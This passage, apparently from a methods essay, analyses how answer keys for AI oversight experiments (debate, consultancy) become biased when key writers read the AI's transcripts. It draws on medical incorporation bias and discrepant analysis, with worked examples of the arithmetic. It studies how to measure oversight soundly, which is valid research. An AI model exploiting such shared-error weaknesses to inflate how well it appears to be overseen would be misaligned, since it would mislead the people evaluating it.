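Random assignment measures the dependence that the designs above try to prevent. Some key writers read the transcript and others answer without it. Each key writer should read it for some questions and not for others, chosen at random. Otherwise, differences in skill or question difficulty could be mistaken for effects of the transcript, as could practice, which clouded the comparison in Olayinka's data. The FDA recommends randomising readers, cases and reading conditions together, and suggests Latin squares, which are grids that spread every reader and condition evenly over the cases.

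Let aB be the accuracy of blind key writers and aX that of exposed ones, and let cB and cX be their error covariances with the judge. By the agreement formula, the judge's agreement with exposed writers minus the judge's agreement with blind writers is

difference = (2aJ − 1)(aX − aB) + 2(cX − cB).

The first term is the effect of any change in the key's accuracy, and the second is the effect of the added dependence. To separate them, the experimenter needs to know the accuracy of the judge, the blind writers and the exposed writer. With two blind writers per question, the experimenter can estimate the judge's accuracy and the blind writers' accuracy, as shown above. The exposed writer's accuracy can then be calculated from how often that writer agrees with a blind one, provided that the two writers' errors are independent.

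In the running example, the agreement rates would be:

| | Blind key writer | Exposed key writer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge | 72.4% | 82% |
| Agreement with another writer who is blind | 82% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy calculated from these rates | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Exposure raises agreement with the judge by 9.6 points. Over the same questions, it lowers the key's accuracy by 12 points, which alone would reduce agreement by 0.56 × 0.12, or 6.7 points. The added dependence therefore accounts for 9.6 + 6.7 = 16.3 points, and the covariance is half of that, 0.082. Halving 9.6 points without correcting for the change in accuracy would give 0.048. With 500 questions, the 9.6-point difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the effect of a transcript this influential would be easy to detect.

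Shared difficulty also affects the covariance estimate less than the accuracy estimates. Suppose every pair of readers, blind or exposed, shares 30 extra mistakes per 1,000 questions because some questions are hard for everyone. The writers' estimated accuracy is then 0.94 instead of 0.90, and the judges' is 0.83 instead of 0.78. But the estimated effect of the transcript on the covariance is 0.084, almost the same as the true 0.082, because the difficulty affects the judge's agreement with blind and exposed writers equally.

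Smaller effects are harder to interpret. Suppose that exposure raises the judge's agreement with the key by 2.8 points. Reading the transcripts may have improved the key writers' accuracy from 90% to 95% without making their errors depend on the judge's. Or their accuracy may be unchanged, and the covariance between their errors and the judge's may have risen by 0.014. Exposed writers would agree with blind writers on 86% of questions under the first explanation and 82% under the second. With 500 questions, the standard error of that four-point difference is about 1.7 points, so the sample is barely enough to distinguish the two explanations.

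Consultancy allows a more direct measurement that needs no answer key at all. The experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the consultant argues for A or for B. A blind key writer will pick the option argued for on about half of the questions. Let sK be the share of questions on which an exposed key writer picks it, and sJ the share on which the judge does. The consultant is wrong half the time, so m(1 − m) is ¼, and a reader's error rate is higher by 2s − 1 when the consultant is wrong than when it is right. The covariance created by the consultant's choice of side is therefore

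¼ × (2sJ − 1) × (2sK − 1) = (sJ − ½)(sK − ½).

The judge in the earlier example always believes the consultant, and the key writers accept every correct argument and 40% of the wrong ones. In that case sJ is 1, sK is 0.7 and the covariance is 0.10, which explains why the judge scored 70% against the answer key while being right half the time.

This works because the coin toss makes the consultant's side unrelated to the truth. It doesn't work for open consultancy or debate. It also misses some dependence within consultancy, because some wrong arguments are more convincing than others, and the judge and key writer may both be persuaded by the same ones.

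### An answer before reading and another after

A key writer can also answer each question before and after reading the transcript, giving both a blind and an exposed answer. Medical researchers call this *staged unblinding* when a panel makes a diagnosis without the result of the test under study and then again with it. Only two of the 81 studies in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* used it. The FDA describes a similar design, sequential reading, for software that a doctor consults only after reading the image unaided.

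The first answer, given before the writer reads the transcript, serves as the key, and the transcript can't influence it if the writer can't go back and edit it. The second answer shows how the transcript would have changed the key. Two key writers who each answer twice provide every figure in the table of agreement rates above. The accuracy of a writer who has read the transcript should be measured by comparing one writer's second answer with the other's first, because two answers by the same person will share that person's mistakes.

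People are often reluctant to abandon an answer they have given, so the second answer probably understates how much the transcript would influence someone who read it before forming an opinion. In the running example, if writers kept their first answer on a random half of the questions regardless of what they read, the covariance between judge and second answer would be 0.041 instead of 0.082. But people sometimes change their answers just because they have had longer to think. An experimenter can measure this by asking some writers to reconsider without a transcript.

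Writers might also put less effort into the first answer if they know they will get help. Baltay and colleagues tested whether the procedure itself changed performance by comparing the diagnoses students made before seeing the classifier's verdict with those the same students made in the session without AI. The same comparison would work for key writers if some of them answered without expecting a transcript.

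### Blinding rules in medical test evaluation

When an expert panel uses the result of the test under study to decide whether a patient is ill, medical researchers call the resulting error *incorporation bias*. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* warns that panels may give the test too much weight, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Panel members were blind to the test in only 31% of the 81 studies reviewed, and 83% of the studies left out at least one important detail of how the panel worked. The review does not recommend blinding in every case, because experts who lack the result may make more mistakes.

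Reviewers commonly use a questionnaire called QUADAS-2 to rate the risk of bias in studies of diagnostic tests. In the version that NICE's *Tools and resources* reproduces, reviewers answer whether the people interpreting the test did so without knowing the reference standard's result, and consider whether the people applying the reference standard were blind to the test. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, only 14 of 34 studies reported the second kind of blinding.

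QUADAS-2 lets reviewers decide how much the answer to each of its questions matters. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI systems that read dental X-rays, added a question about whether annotators were blind to the model's output. If they weren't, that alone put the study's reference standard at high risk of bias, on the grounds that exposure directly biases the accuracy estimate. An oversight study whose key writers had read the AI's arguments would get the same rating.

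A new version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, it covers participants, the test under study, the target condition and the analysis, and no longer has a section named after the reference standard. Reviewers first describe the ideal trial for their question, then rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of rating the study as a whole, as they did before. Separate ratings would suit an oversight experiment that scored the same judges against both a blind and an exposed key, because reviewers could rate the two scores differently.

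Guidelines for authors focus on disclosure. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a paper on the accuracy of a medical AI system should report. Under item 17b of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors state whether those who assessed the reference standard had access to clinical information and the results of the test under study. Item 12 covers who annotated the data, with what experience, and how. A study in which every annotator had seen the AI's output could satisfy both items by reporting that fact. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for orthopaedic research, has a similar reporting requirement but also describes blinding as crucial.

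The FDA's nonbinding 2022 guidance on image-marking software recommends that manufacturers describe how they established the truth about each case and, where appropriate, report confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in that truth. This would help with random errors in the key, but widening the interval does not correct an inflated score. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that product labelling describe the criteria and expertise behind the reference standard.

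The rule that reference readers must be blind to the test's result isn't enough for an oversight experiment, where the result is the judge's verdict. A key writer who never sees a verdict but reads every transcript follows the rule and can still share all the transcript-driven errors described above. The transcript is closer to the clinical information in item 17b than to the test's result, since the doctor who interprets a test and the expert who settles the diagnosis may both have read the same notes. An equivalent rule for oversight would have to blind key writers to the verdicts, the transcripts, and any summaries of the AI's arguments that might reach them in other ways.

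## What a blind key misses, and what happens when experts revise it

A key writer who never sees the AI's arguments can't learn from them. Some of those arguments will be right where the expert is wrong, so an expert who reads them may write a more accurate key.

### Errors that AI systems have found in answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems. Mathematicians wrote the problems and answers, and other mathematicians reviewed each one. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, also had a random subsample reviewed a second time, and those reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

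On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The corrected version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), came out a month later and lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

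The 42% includes flawed problem statements as well as wrong answers, so the share of wrong answers in the key was probably lower. The two reviews may also have counted different things as errors. Even so, the difference between 5% and 42% suggests that the experts who checked the problems without AI help missed most of their flaws.

Mathematics suits this kind of correction because an expert can often test an AI's objection by calculation. FrontierMath's answers are also large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, which a guesser would get right less than 1% of the time, so an answer that a model and the key reach independently is very likely to be right. On a two-option question about law or history, a match is much weaker evidence, and an expert may have no quick way to refute a persuasive objection to a correct answer.

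Digital Applied (2026), a technology company's blog, reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version while their rankings stayed similar. Scores would rise if the old key had marked correct answers as wrong, but also if reviewers had been too ready to accept the models' answers, so the rise alone doesn't show that the corrections were right.

### Accuracy against independence

Suppose that experts who work blind write a key that is 85% accurate, and that reading the transcripts would raise this to 95%. The judge is right 75% of the time. By the bias formula for shared errors, with an error covariance c that is zero or positive:

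| | Blind key | Exposed key |
|---|---|---|
| Key's accuracy | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Covariance with the judge | 0 | 0 to 0.0375 |
| Judge's score | 0.675 | 0.725 to 0.80 |
| Error in the score | 0.075 too low | 0.025 too low to 0.05 too high |
| Score after the standard correction | 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.83 |

An experimenter who reports only the raw score should prefer the exposed key here, because its largest possible error is smaller than the blind key's error. The blind key is better only if the experimenter can correct for its mistakes, which requires knowing roughly how accurate it is. As in the earlier example, misjudging that accuracy by five points moves the corrected score by three or four points, nearly as much as the exposed key's largest possible error.

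If two blind key writers make independent errors, their agreement rate on 500 questions would estimate the key's accuracy well enough, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Nobody has measured c for an exposed key, and collecting more questions would not reveal it.

The blind key is less accurate, so it also gives a less precise estimate. The correction divides the judge's margin by 0.70 for the blind key and by 0.90 for the exposed one, which magnifies random error along with the margin. Even if the exposed key's errors were independent of the judge's, the blind key would require about 1.8 times as many questions for an equally precise estimate.

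The case for the blind key is stronger when comparing protocols. With a blind key, the measured gap is 70% of the true gap, and the better protocol always scores higher. With the exposed key, the worse protocol could score higher whenever the true gap is below 7.5 points, because judges in one protocol might share all of the key's mistakes while judges in the other share no more than chance predicts.

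Medical statisticians have found the same tension in *composite* reference standards, which combine several imperfect tests. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, analysed composites that count a patient as ill if any component test is positive. Adding tests makes such a composite better at finding the disease but, unless every test has perfect specificity, worse at clearing healthy people. They conclude that the composite is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect test only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of those of the test being evaluated. An exposed key writer also combines two sources, their own knowledge and the transcript, and the judge has read the same transcript, so their errors may not be independent.

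### Rereading only the disagreements

Rechecking a whole key takes a lot of work, and the obvious shortcut is to recheck only the questions on which the judge and key differ. Medical researchers call this *discrepant analysis*. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference, accept the result wherever the two agree, and use a third test, the *resolver*, to settle disagreements.

Take the familiar 1,000 questions, with a judge who is right on 75% and a blind key that is right on 90%, and independent errors. The judge and key disagree on 300. Experts reread those 300 with the transcript. They fix 60 of the 75 wrong key answers, but the transcript also talks them out of about 22 of the 225 right ones:

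| | Before rereading | After rereading |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 675 | 735 |
| Judge right, key wrong | 75 | 15 |
| Judge wrong, key right | 225 | 203 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 47 |
| Key's accuracy | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Judge's score | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The key has improved by nearly four points, and the judge's score has gone from 5 points too low to about 3 points too high. Every change to the key, right or wrong, turns a disagreement with the judge into an agreement, so the experts' rereading can only raise the judge's score. The experts never look at the 25 questions on which the judge and key made the same mistake.

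The standard correction makes the estimate of the judge's accuracy worse when applied to the revised key. Using that key's true accuracy of 94%, it gives 0.82 instead of the correct 0.75, which it gave with the original key.

Subtil and colleagues derive the covariance that the procedure itself creates between a test and its revised reference. When the original errors are independent and symmetric, their formula reduces to

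covariance = aJ(1 − aJ) × (share of questions on which the key and the resolver would disagree).

If the experts reread everything and behaved as they did on the 300, they would correct the key on 8% of questions and introduce an error on 9%, disagreeing with it on 17% in total. The covariance would then be 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.17, or 0.032.

The formula has this shape because the revised key is a majority vote among the judge, the original key and the resolver. If the judge and key agree, they outvote the resolver, so there is no need to consult it. Otherwise, the resolver's answer becomes the revised key. So whenever the key and resolver would differ, the judge's own answer determines what counts as correct.

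The effect is largest for a judge who is guessing. That judge scores 0.50 against the blind key, the correct score for guessing, but about 0.585 against a key revised after the same kind of rereading.

Other judges don't get the same benefit. Suppose a second judge is also 75% accurate, and its errors are independent of everyone else's. The second judge scores 0.72 against the key that experts revised after disagreements with the first judge, while the first judge scores 0.78. The same could happen if a benchmark's maintainers revised it after disagreements with one company's models and then ranked every company's models on it.

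The example assumes that the experts rarely give up a right answer. The key is right on three quarters of the disagreements, so the experts have three times as many chances to introduce an error as to correct one. If the transcripts persuaded them to abandon 30% of the right answers instead of 10%, the key would lose about 68 right answers and gain 60. It would be slightly less accurate than before, but the judge's score would rise to 0.83.

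### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Discrepant analysis spread in the 1990s with DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia. The traditional reference was cell culture, which seldom gave a false positive but missed many infections. Scoring the new tests against culture would therefore count any infections that only they detected as false positives. Researchers often retested only the samples that were positive on the new test and negative on culture, so the retest could raise the new test's measured accuracy but never lower it.

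Alula Hadgu, the method's most persistent critic, argued in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (1996) that its estimates of sensitivity and specificity are too high even when the resolver is perfect. In the worked example, if the experts fixed all 75 wrong answers and introduced no new errors, the judge would score 0.775, still 2.5 points too high, because the 25 shared mistakes would keep counting as correct. Defenders replied that the specificity estimates were usually less biased than those based on culture alone, and that the remaining bias was small. Hadgu disputed this in *Discrepant analysis* and rejected the method in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (2000).

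Most authorities have sided with him. The FDA's guidance on reporting diagnostic studies specifically criticizes discrepant testing, and Subtil and colleagues report that the agency considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* cites it as an example of how a study can introduce bias.

The defence has some force, though, when the reference is much worse than the new test. Subtil and colleagues included discrepant analysis in their comparison of methods despite the criticism of it. They considered a new test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, where the reference and the resolver each had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, one person in ten had the disease, and all errors were independent. By their formulas, the new test's measured sensitivity would be 0.56 against the reference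 alone, which is 34 points too low, and 0.94 after discrepant analysis, which is 4 points too high. Across the conditions they tried with independent errors, discrepant analysis overstated sensitivity by only 0.02 to 0.05, and they judged it the best of the methods in most cases.

Letting a new test help decide its own reference answers does little harm when the test is more accurate than the other sources used to decide them. A judge in an oversight experiment is usually less accurate than the key, so its input is less useful. In the worked example, the revised score is still about two points closer to the truth than the raw score. But an experimenter who knows the blind key's accuracy can correct the raw score, whereas correcting the revised score would require knowing how often the experts fixed wrong answers, how often they changed right answers to wrong ones, and how many mistakes they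 never reviewed.

Medical researchers still retest samples when two tests disagree. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, published in 2026, retested 62 discrepant results, of which 34 stayed unresolved. After retesting, the share of the comparison tests' positives that the panel also found rose to 95.3%.

### Keeping the blind key and rereading a sample

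An experimenter can learn from the transcripts while keeping the blind key fixed and using it for the main score. Experts then reread random samples of both the agreements and the disagreements, and the experimenter reports their findings beside the main score.

In the example, the experts might reread 100 of the 700 agreements and 100 of the 300 disagreements, which is less work than rereading all 300 disagreements. Suppose for now that they always reach the right answer. They should find the key wrong on three or four questions in the first sample and 25 in the second. Scaled up, this gives about 25 shared mistakes among the agreements and 75 questions among the disagreements where the judge was right. The judge's accuracy is then

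(700 − 25 + 75) / 1,000 = 0.75.

The samples also show that the key is wrong on about 25 + 75 = 100 questions, the figure required for the standard correction. The experimenter then has two estimates of the judge's accuracy, one from the count above and one from correcting the blind score. Sampling alone gives each estimate a standard error of less than two points.

A large difference between the two estimates is a sign of shared errors. For example, if the key were not blind and c were 0.05, the judge and key would agree on 800 questions and both be wrong on 75 of them. The experts would then find about nine wrong answers in a sample of 100 agreements. The count would still give 0.75, but the correction would give 0.875.

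The experts can also be wrong, most likely on the questions where the judge and key share a mistake, because the transcript that misled both may mislead them too. Suppose c is 0.05 and the experts catch only 15 of the 75 shared mistakes, fix 20 of the 25 answers where only the key is wrong, and change no correct answers to wrong ones. The count then comes to 0.805, and 60 of the shared mistakes stay hidden. The experts should therefore work out each answer from sources before they open the transcript. The experimenter should also mix the two samples and not tell the experts which questions the judge and key disagreed on, since that would encourage them to doubt the key.

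Medical researchers have also tried sampling the agreements. In their 2019 review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues describe modified versions of discrepant analysis that send some of the agreeing cases to the resolver. They say more research is needed to show whether this removes or reduces the bias. The experts who checked the key for *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* similarly reviewed one random sample of problems and one sample of disputed problems.

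Reporting the two results separately also has a precedent. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, reports what additional assays found in the discordant samples but keeps the performance figures from the original comparison. An oversight paper could do the same, and also report how many key answers the experts changed and how many of those changes favoured the judge.

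Experimenters may want to reuse the revised key in their next experiment because it is more accurate, but this is risky if they revised it only where the judge disagreed. In the worked example, the judge shared 25 of the key's 100 mistakes before the rereading and 47 of its 62 mistakes afterwards. A new judge who reads similar arguments is likely to repeat many of those 47 mistakes, which will be scored as correct against the revised key.
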